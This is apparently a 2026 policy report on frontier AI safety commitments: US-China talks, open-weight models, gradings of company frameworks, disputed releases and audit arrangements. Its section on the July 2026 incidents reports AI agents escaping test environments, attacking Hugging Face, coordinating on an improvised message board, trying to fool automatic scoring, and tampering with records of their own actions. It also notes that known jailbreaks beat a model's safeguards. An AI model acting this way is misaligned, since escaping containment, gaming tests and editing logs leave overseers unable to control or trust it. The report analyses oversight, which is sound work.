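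*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) presents differing impressions from visitors to the conference. Alvin Wang Graylin found that companies mostly treat safety as compliance with government rules, which are mainly about information and political content, and that loss of control was "largely absent from lab priorities". Paul Triolo saw a maturing network of institutes that test frontier models and study catastrophic risk. Both can be right, because Graylin was describing companies and Triolo was describing testing institutes. Triolo notes little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory, the strongest of the testers, has legal power to demand a company's model before release. The laboratory also builds models that compete with the ones it would be judging.

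Graylin's observation matters more to an American developer wondering whether a Chinese rival would hold back a dangerous model, because the institutes know how to recognise such a model but the companies decide when to release it.

Several people whom Graylin met blamed American chip controls for the thin safety work. They argued that a laboratory short of computing power will cut corners on testing, and that the American government would sell it more chips if it cared about safety. The first claim is plausible, but a company that simply wanted more chips would also make the second, and nothing would stop it from using them to train a larger model. If the American government took the argument seriously, it could offer computing time for evaluations only, which would at least show how much the companies wanted it for that purpose.

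### Why promises don't fit open-weight models

Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so anyone can download and run them. Most of the safeguards that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google promise against biological misuse work only while the company runs the model on its own machines. When people run a model on their own computers, its developer can't monitor them or use a classifier to block answers. Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and the developer can't recall it. Promises to protect weights from theft don't apply to weights that the company publishes.

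A company that publishes weights therefore has to deal with all of a model's dangers before release. It can keep dangerous material out of the training data, measure how dangerous the model becomes once someone has retrained it, or decide not to publish. Before OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as harmful as it could and checked the result against its High threshold. So a capability threshold can work for an open-weight model, but the company has to rely on it almost entirely because it can't count on filters and monitoring after release.

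Under the Chinese clause, a company that publishes a model openly should take "appropriate safety measures". This is more than the Seoul text offers on open release, but it is still very little. Either a licence that forbids users to build weapons or months of retraining tests might count as appropriate.

The mismatch weakens the American promises as well. Suppose an American company keeps a model behind filters because it could help someone make a pathogen, and six months later a Chinese company publishes the weights of a model with the same ability. The six-month delay could be very valuable if governments use it to improve the screening of DNA orders or stock vaccines. But the American company bears the cost of the filters for as long as it sells the model, and its executives will notice that anyone can now download the ability they were guarding against for free. An American open-weight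 release would have the same effect, but the problem is greater with China because open release is much more central to the industry's business there.

Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese users pay little for text models, so Chinese companies' growth comes from abroad, where open models attract developers. DeepSeek, now partly state-owned, intends to keep publishing its weights. Xi has backed open source as a way to share AI with poorer countries. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China argues in DigiChina's forum that open source gives China a rare chance to make the world dependent on Chinese technology. A promise to withhold the weights of models above some threshold would hurt Chinese companies more than Anthropic, which doesn't publish weights anyway, so Chinese negotiators could reasonably see it as a rule that American firms had written for their competitors.

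The Chinese side also has a safety argument for open models. Hugging Face defended itself in July 2026 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. A rule that kept all capable models closed would have left the defenders without it.

The Chinese government may restrict open release for its own reasons. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Chinese authorities were considering export controls on the most advanced models, though laboratory leaders told Graylin that nobody had pressed them to close their weights. Arcesati points out that such controls could reflect fear of what the models might do or a wish to keep valuable know-how in China. The rules would depend on the motive. A government worried about pathogens would care most about biological capability, whereas one protecting its industry would restrict the best models regardless of their particular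 capabilities and lift the restriction once foreign developers had caught up.

### A cooperation organisation without the West

The day before the 2026 conference opened, 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Graylin and colleagues list Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Serbia among the members reported so far. No major Western democracy has joined. Xi announced 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, as well as cooperation centres with the African Union and with ASEAN, the association of south-east Asian states.

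The organisation's members are states, and its early programme covers skills and access to technology, with no evident role for company safety frameworks. A government that joins can get training for its engineers without asking whether the models they learn on have passed a threshold.

Graylin thinks that China intends to compete with Western-led institutions, but that the programme overlaps with the United Nations' aims for poorer countries. He recommends that Western governments seek observer status and help with technical standards for evaluation. Schaefer is waiting to see whether a broader range of countries signs up, since China's earlier attempts to found technology bodies have not gone especially well. Membership has not kept governments out of safety diplomacy. Kazakhstan, a member, also backed the September call for control of frontier models.

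### The dialogue and the incident channel

The US and Chinese governments have meanwhile begun to talk directly. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety. The former officials in Chow's report favoured the talks partly because the United States would learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. China's negotiators can see that too, which gives them a reason to share less.

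The first session of the US-China dialogue on AI took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Trump, who was about to receive Xi at the White House, posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is." He added, Roytburg reports, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice).

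At the summit, the two governments nevertheless agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November, and to open a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House describes both agreements using its preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports the same two agreements in its own wording. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working-level contacts it set up.

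Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was still unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. If an agent escapes from a test environment in California and its developer shuts it down within an hour, one government might report it at once while the other might consider it the company's private matter. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, wanted the November meeting to settle which events the two sides must report, how quickly and with what information. It also wanted a shared classification of risks as a first step, and consequences for a side that failed to report.

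On 10 November, Bessent said he expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The day after the meeting, Bessent announced a more specific agreement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he told CNBC the leaders had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

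That goes further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, if both governments interpret it the same way. Xinhua's account of the meeting includes Xi's general remark about human control but nothing about military operations.

It is unclear whether the dialogue session due by November took place. Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor Bessent's interview mentions it, and there is no public result on testing before release or on the definition of an incident. On 24 November the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the session as scheduled for that month. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

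The rivalry continued alongside the talks. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened controls on advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms rent. Disputes over chips and export controls were still unresolved when the leaders parted (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). In the interview in which he announced the military agreement, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that American laboratories had to stay ahead of them.

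### Common ground, or a separate track

Company commitments made abroad have served as a model for companies in China. The Chinese text of 2024 was modeled partly on the Seoul commitments, and the Shanghai laboratory drew on the methods of foreign evaluators. This borrowing is documented and happened without any agreement between the US and Chinese governments.

There is no comparable evidence from the talks between states, which have so far proceeded separately from the commitments. As reported in the press, neither government's account of the September agreement mentions the Seoul commitments or the Chinese ones. The incident channel resembles Amodei's request to the Security Council, as Roytburg points out. But according to Berkowitz, Bessent had been working on the channel with Chinese officials the weekend before the speech, so the speech can't have been its source. The leaders' agreement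 on military decisions concerns the conduct of armed forces, which the company commitments don't address.

Bessent's proposed exchange on testing could build on the voluntary commitments. Signatories on both sides have already promised to test their models before release, so officials would compare methods their own companies use, and neither government would have to accept a foreign rule. The incident channel would depend even more on the companies, because a government can pass on only what it knows. Neither text clearly requires a developer to report an incident to its government, although Beijing has other ways of finding out. If a company keeps a model's escape to itself for two months, its government may be unable to warn the other over the hotline during that time.

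Most of the bolder proposals for joining the two tracks come from analysts. In January 2025 Singer hoped that more Chinese firms would sign the Seoul commitments in Paris, and that companies could put up "temporary scaffolding" until governments built something permanent. Gilad Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for Caixin, argues that the dialogue should next address what developers must do before they release a system. That would bring the content of company frameworks into the talks and raise the question of when a company must not release a system, which the Chinese commitments leave out.

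Graylin would start with more modest steps, a shared vocabulary for incidents and a set of tests that both countries recognise. He cites the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which American and Soviet negotiators concluded even though they expected their countries to remain adversaries. Several people he met in Shanghai volunteered their support for an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. He also advises Americans to talk about terrorists and criminals misusing AI rather than about loss of control, which he thought unlikely to interest Chinese regulators. Xi's later remarks suggest that Chinese leaders will at least discuss loss of control, but misuse is still easier to agree on because neither government has to admit that its own companies might lose control of a model.

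Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for global AI governance, while also holding talks with the United States (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI, so a shared set of tests would probably have to begin between the two countries' institutes.

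Open weights would make it easier for the two countries to test each other's models. An American institute can download a Chinese open-weight model and run any test it likes, without asking Beijing or the developer. A Chinese institute can test a closed American model only as far as the company's terms of access allow, and it cannot check the version that staff use internally. If the two governments ever agree on a common test, American companies will have to give outside testers more additional access than Chinese companies will before both sides can believe the results.

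## Whether companies have kept their commitments

Common tests would let governments compare models, but they wouldn't show whether a developer had kept its promises. Each Seoul signatory promised to publish a safety framework and follow it, which only helps if the framework is good. A company can do well on one of these points and badly on another. Cohere has published a framework, but the most detailed grading so far ranks it last of twelve. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments and has published no framework, but Zhang and colleagues note that it has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack without releasing the results.

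### Which signatories have published a framework

Twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories have published a framework for severe risks. Zhang and colleagues counted eight that had not, including all three Chinese signatories, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names them.

| What the signatory has published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework for severe risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
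| Related document only | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Some counts give six failures instead of eight because they leave out IBM and Samsung. Eight is fairer, since companies committed in Seoul to a framework "focused on severe risks" and neither IBM's nor Samsung's document fits that description.

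METR's list dates from December 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026, has more recent information on two of the missing firms. It found that Zhipu, which now trades abroad as Z.ai, still had no published framework, and it recommended that Mistral publish a full one. Nothing in the index raises the count above twelve. METR's list is still the most recent full survey for the other four firms with no framework.

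Some of these gaps matter more than others. Inflection AI lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before the Seoul summit and no longer competes at the frontier, so a framework from it would protect few people. Zhipu's gap matters more, because its models are good enough that Hugging Face used one to defend itself in July 2026. Mistral has signed the European code of practice, which requires a framework for the EU's AI Office, so it may have written one that only regulators can read. That would be better than nothing, but it wouldn't meet the company's Seoul commitment to publish.

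Even some of the twelve companies published their frameworks late. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit in February 2025 and didn't finish it until August. California has required large developers to publish frameworks since January 2026, so a new framework is now weak evidence that a company keeps its voluntary commitments.

Fewer companies publish the results of their tests. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of any risk evaluation.

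### How graders rate the documents

SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, has produced the most detailed grading. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve documents against 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, what it does about them and who is in charge. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 25% on one it partly addresses and 100% on one it meets to the highest standard, and firm wording such as "we will" earns more than "we may consider".

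Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had written on each criterion would score 51%. Companies could therefore improve a great deal by borrowing from one another, but about half of what the graders were looking for appears in none of the documents.

Governance is the area where companies could improve most by adopting each other's provisions. The median score there is 20%, but a framework combining the best existing provisions would score 75%. Seven companies score zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic describes a post resembling an executive risk officer, although appointing one requires no scientific breakthrough. In risk analysis, even the best provisions combined would score only 28%, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do it well.

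Every company scores below 25% for stating the maximum risk it will accept, because companies use words like "severe" and "acceptable" instead of measurable limits. Every company scores 10% or less for having a process to find kinds of danger that nobody has listed yet. On loss of control, most frameworks describe research the company hopes to do instead of safeguards it will apply.

These percentages measure companies against a benchmark that Stelling and colleagues call aspirational, not the share of promises that companies have kept. Nuclear operators have had decades to develop the practices in the benchmark. The criteria also give companies credit for having a provision, whatever its quality, so a firm could set a threshold too high to catch a dangerous model and still score well. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third, but it discloses this and publishes the reasoning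 behind all 780 scores, so readers can check whether it scored G42 too generously.

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigned in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models, grades companies using a panel instead of a long checklist. For the July 2026 edition of its index, seven academics and policy experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks. They gave letter grades from A to F and chose their own weights, and the institute averaged the results. The table shows the institute's grades beside SaferAI's scores.

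| Company | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues (2025) | Framework grade, Future of Life Institute (2026) | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| G42 | 24% | – | – |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | – | – |
| Amazon | 18% | – | – |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |
| Nvidia | 16% | – | – |
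| Magic | 11% | – | – |
| Naver | 10% | – | – |
| Cohere | 8% | – | – |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | No framework | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F | F |
| Mistral AI | No framework | F | F |

Both gradings rank Anthropic and OpenAI highest, although their methods differ and SaferAI scored Anthropic's 2025 policy, not the 2026 versions. They disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead because its framework sets out concrete threat scenarios and more detailed monitoring after release, while Google's relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". In a third rating, AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Graders who also count safety research and reports on individual models tend to rate Google higher than Meta.

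The panel's grades are harder to interpret than SaferAI's scores. Zhipu and Alibaba each received a D- even though neither has a framework, and the institute explains that their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. The panel's written criticisms are more useful than its grades because anyone can check them against the companies' documents. The panel criticizes OpenAI for letting company leaders override the Safety Advisory Group, and Google DeepMind for leaving it unclear which body could stop a release without the executives' agreement. It also finds that xAI has no procedure connecting the crossing of a threshold to the decision to deploy, which in the panel's view makes the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

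The panel also found that four leading companies had weakened earlier pledges to pause, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as the voluntary system eroding before governments had a durable replacement. A company can avoid breaking a pledge by weakening it before it applies.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Reviewers for the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) noted a "persistent gap" between the frameworks companies publish and what they do. That gap is difficult to measure. In the most systematic attempt, Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories of the older pledge to the White House.

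The researchers divided the pledge's eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. For each indicator, they gave a yes or no answer on whether a company had published enough to show that it had done what the indicator described. For the commitment to test models by attacking them, for instance, one indicator covers tests by staff, another covers tests by outsiders, and a third covers whether the tests addressed all the risks that the White House had named. Two researchers scored every company separately, agreed on about three quarters of the 480 answers, and settled the rest with their colleagues. They counted only what the companies themselves had released by the end of 2024.

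The mean score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3% (25 of the 30 indicators), followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 76.7% and Microsoft at 73.3%. Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than fifteen months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspect that the pledge suited the first group's existing business better.

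Companies scored lowest on showing that they protect model weights from theft, with eleven of the sixteen scoring zero. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% for this commitment. Its results section gives 22.9%, which cannot be right, because none of the other five companies satisfied all three indicators and the average therefore cannot exceed about 21%. The second-lowest average, 34.4%, was for rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses. That is odd, because a company that offers such rewards has good reason to advertise them.

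The highest scores are less impressive than they look. Companies averaged 92.2% on labelling AI-generated images and audio, but half of them received the points despite making no models that produce either. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which they already had a commercial reason to do. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models.

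A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its word, not that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to report publicly. A firm with excellent security might keep the details private to avoid helping thieves, although at least one company met each security indicator, which shows that some disclosure can be safe. Scores can also be too high. Meta earned the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety charities, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting abuse there. The study also doesn't show what the companies would have done without the pledge. For example, they had been publishing their models' capabilities long before the White House asked them to.

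Wang and colleagues blame much of this uncertainty on the pledge, which included no way to monitor what companies did. They suggest that signatories publish a report six months after signing, listing what they did under each commitment. If the White House had asked for these reports in 2023, most of the study's 480 questions would have been much easier to answer.

### Disputed releases

Disputes over particular models reveal more about conduct, because a critic has to say which promise the company broke and the company usually replies.

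The earliest dispute was over testing in Britain. After the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said leading companies had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Politico reported the following April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the UK AI Safety Institute their newest models in advance, while Google DeepMind had given it some access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said testing before release was a nice idea but very hard to put into practice. Nick Clegg of Meta said companies couldn't jump through hoops in every country and that Meta dealt mainly with the American institute.

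Neither man denied the report, but it is hard to say that the companies had broken a commitment. The summit's published text said that governments and companies should work together on testing, and no company had signed a promise to hand over a particular model by a particular date. Sunak had described the testing as agreed, which went further than the text. The companies were slow to act, but before the end of 2024 the British and American institutes had jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model ahead of release.

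In March 2025 Google released a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that it called experimental, without a safety report, and published a short report about three weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK institute, had examined the model, but it confirmed that the institute had received the model only after release. Under the Seoul commitments, companies agreed to consider outsiders' tests "as appropriate", with no deadline for safety reports, so Google can defend its conduct on the wording. Its defence is weaker on the purpose of the commitments, because a safety report is most useful before people start using a model, and people were already using this one.

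OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report because it did not consider the model a frontier model. That is plausible, since the company already had stronger models, but the case also shows that a developer can exempt a model from a commitment by describing the model differently.

The case against xAI is stronger. Stelling and colleagues point out that the company released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a report on its test results, although its framework committed it to sharing such results. An adviser to xAI said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, and the company published a report in August. That month it also finished its framework, removing specific capability thresholds that had been in the draft. Grok 4 scored above the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests. By removing them, xAI avoided having to explain why it was selling a model that exceeded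 them.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company rated "High" for cyberattack capability, without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour its framework requires at that level. OpenAI replied that the framework requires those safeguards only for models that can also work on their own for long periods, and that this one couldn't. The two sides disagreed about the meaning of a single phrase in the framework. Outsiders can show that such a rule is unclear, but they can rarely show that a company has broken it.

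Companies have also kept burdensome promises. In May 2025 Anthropic could not clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's threshold for help with weapons, so it applied the ASL-3 protections described earlier, as Zhang and colleagues record. This is how an if-then commitment should work. Anthropic still released the model, so the case shows that a company will add safeguards, but not that it would give up a release.

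### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model that the company never meant to release. Staff were measuring how well models could attack software, so they ran them with weaker safeguards than the public versions have.

OpenAI does not clearly appear to have broken any Seoul commitment. It was testing its models, as it had agreed to do under commitment I. Its framework requires safeguards during development only at the "Critical" level, so unless the research model had reached that level, testing it with reduced safeguards broke none of the framework's stopping rules. The Seoul commitments do not cover how securely a company must contain a model during a test.

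The strongest argument that a breach occurred concerns Commitment VI, under which a company reviews its internal governance and gives safety work "sufficient resources". In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have been able to. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, which the security team repaired. The managers in charge of the response either did not know what the earlier team had seen or did not grasp what it meant, and the tests resumed. Failing to pass warnings between teams is a failure of governance. Whether it also shows insufficient resources is a matter of opinion, because the commitment gives no measure of "sufficient".

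The incident also illustrates a weakness that Stelling and colleagues had found in every framework: none had a process for identifying dangers it didn't already list. The frameworks set thresholds for what a single model can do, but in July, agents working on separate test questions shared their discoveries on an improvised message board and together did far more than any could have alone. OpenAI's staff had seen parts of this behavior for weeks.

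OpenAI was slow to notice that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, but it admitted this publicly within a day of finding the evidence. Forlini (2026) gives the timeline in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its agents. It found the evidence on 20 July and took responsibility publicly on 21 July. Companies can disclose only what they have detected, so a transparency commitment achieves little without good monitoring.

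OpenAI deserves credit for how it responded. It published a 37-page report in August and gave METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, about 1,300 records of what the agents did and how they reasoned. The two organisations published 91 pages of their own. The Seoul commitments required none of this, since their reporting clause doesn't mention incidents, but governments wanted this kind of openness when they obtained the commitments. OpenAI also delayed some training runs while it improved its security, a rare documented case of a frontier company slowing down over safety.

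The outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers to their test and wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. Press accounts had described the agents as hacking Hugging Face to steal the answers. Some of the agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. Companies use such records to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a model that edits them undermines the test that an if-then commitment depends on.

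OpenAI limited the outside review to the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the warnings in May or the days after 13 July when nobody at the company knew what its agents had done. The omitted periods would show whether OpenAI's governance worked, but the public has only the company's account of them. Forlini notes that the company also left out the instructions it gave the agents.

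The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic had disclosed escapes similar to OpenAI's, in which agents got out of their test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major companies. Like OpenAI's, these escapes did not clearly break any promise about containment in the Seoul text. The disclosures also don't show which company is safest, because the developers that look hardest and publish most will appear to have the worst records. Duball reports that six companies agreed with the White House in September on independent audits, which could correct for this bias if the auditors also examine the companies that have disclosed nothing.

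## Who checks whether a company does what it promised

Most of these disputes depended on what outsiders could see. Anyone could compare Grok 4's test scores with xAI's draft thresholds, but only people inside OpenAI knew which warnings had reached its managers before July 2026. Checks on companies differ in what the checker can examine and what it may tell others, and these two factors largely determine q, the chance that outsiders discover a breach.

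| Form of checking | What the checker can examine | What everyone else learns |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Everything, since the company checks itself | What the company decides to publish |
| Outside testing of a model | One model, usually for a limited time | Scores and weaknesses, often through the company's own report |
| Audit of company practice | Internal records, staff and unreleased models, within agreed limits | Conclusions, after the company has made its redactions |
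| International verification | Particular facts that two states have agreed to reveal | Enough for the other state to judge for itself |

### From self-report to outside tests

A company's report on itself can be accurate and still mislead. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by a factor of less than two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, where the company gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above two was plausible. The public knows about the difference only because METR had permission to read both versions.

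Outside testing takes some discretion away from the company, because someone else chooses the questions and scores the answers. OpenAI reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for release. Testers need both, because a company can still fix problems found in an early version, but the results may not hold for the released model. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, outsiders examined GPT-5's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems.

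Even a good outside test can't rule out a dangerous ability, and it reveals little about the company. It won't show whether the weights are protected from theft, or whether staff are running a stronger model internally with its safeguards turned down, as OpenAI's staff were in July.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* went further by assessing companies instead of releases. The participating companies gave METR their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and a single public report, which could include non-public facts only with the companies' approval.

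### Testing by governments

A government institute can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that a non-profit lacks. Britain set up its institute in 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

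In joint British and American tests later that year, publicly known tricks got past the built-in safeguards of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most cases. OpenAI's o1 solved 45% of 40 cybersecurity challenges, while the best model the Americans compared it with solved 35%. Both companies released their models, and the institutes had no power to stop them.

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a wider voluntary scheme under which developers share advanced models with the government. An earlier draft gave officials 90 days to review a model. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the signed order allows 30 days, after the industry pushed back. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the order but told reporters that "voluntary frameworks are not enough" and that the government needed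 power to block dangerous releases, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

A White House meeting with leading developers in August produced another voluntary framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government did not publish it. Without the text, voters and foreign officials can't tell whether a company has followed the framework.

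Several governments' institutes also test models together. They formed a network in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the European Union, but not China. Since December 2025 it has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that drops the word "safety" and describes a scientific group more than a supervisor.

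In the network's first joint exercise, on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1, the institutes found that small differences in how they set up a test could change the score. In the second, they gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, from French to Telugu. The strength of the models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, as did the reliability of the AI models that helped grade the answers, which the institutes compared with human graders. A third exercise, in 2025, focused on how to test whether AI agents would leak private data, commit fraud or attack computers.

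None of the exercises checked whether a developer had kept a promise, but they are still useful for such checks. If institutes in Tokyo and London get different scores for the same model, they need to know how much of the difference comes from their own methods before either suspects the developer of supplying them with different versions.

### The White House accord

The signatories of the White House accord promised to let outsiders check their companies as well as their models. The text is one page long. Official statements from December list six signatories, including SpaceX in place of its subsidiary xAI. Amazon and Microsoft signed the Seoul commitments but not the accord.

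The accord calls for four layers of checking, set out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord originally had no dates, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Layer | Task | Deadline |
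|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they pursue the aims their developer intends) during training and use; keep them from getting into computer systems in unintended ways | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any faults | In place by 31 December 2026 |
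| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the control teams and both sets of auditors; make sure that the company fixes faults | First review of compliance by 31 January 2027, as an aim |

The task force, officially the Super Intelligence Force, answers to the White House, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks, and the control of models. The 120-day period ends in mid-February, so the companies will have to settle their minimum standards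 before the government finishes deciding what it wants from them.

Under the timetable, a company must hire its auditor by the end of December but need not have minimum standards until the end of January, so the auditor may have no standards to audit against for a month. Nobody has set a date for the auditor to finish.

The subject of the audit is also unsettled. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the controls should "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas", but IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese technology report, notes that nobody has fully defined those areas. The auditor's job is to assess the accord's own controls, which is narrower than checking whether a company has followed its safety framework. A company could have excellent controls against runaway agents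 but have quietly raised its threshold for biological weapons, and the accord would not require the auditor to mention the change.

Each AI company chooses its own auditor. An audit can still be useful under this arrangement, since listed companies choose their financial auditors too. But financial auditors check accounts against published rules, and a regulator inspects their work and can fine or ban them. AI auditors have no comparable rules or regulator, so a company can look for a lenient one with little risk that anyone will notice.

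The auditor's findings go to the board committee. The terms that Mascellino describes don't oblige the company to show them to the government, its rivals or the public. If the committee reads a damning report and does nothing, only the auditor, the directors and some of the staff know about it. The White House has announced no penalty for a company that ignores its auditor or never hires one. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, Duball reports, argued that it is very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models.

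### What the accord's supporters and critics argue

David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, presented the accord as a success in itself because the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was more measured: in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but finds that it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Two signatories, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, each called the accord a start.

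OpenAI's troubles are a better argument for the accord than any of these endorsements. On the day of the signing, as Basu notes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings some months before the attack on Hugging Face. An internal team with a duty to report to directors would have given staff another way to raise those warnings. Directors who receive a written warning also find it harder to claim later that they didn't know. The companies could make improvements like these within months, without a new law or agreement on what a threshold should be.

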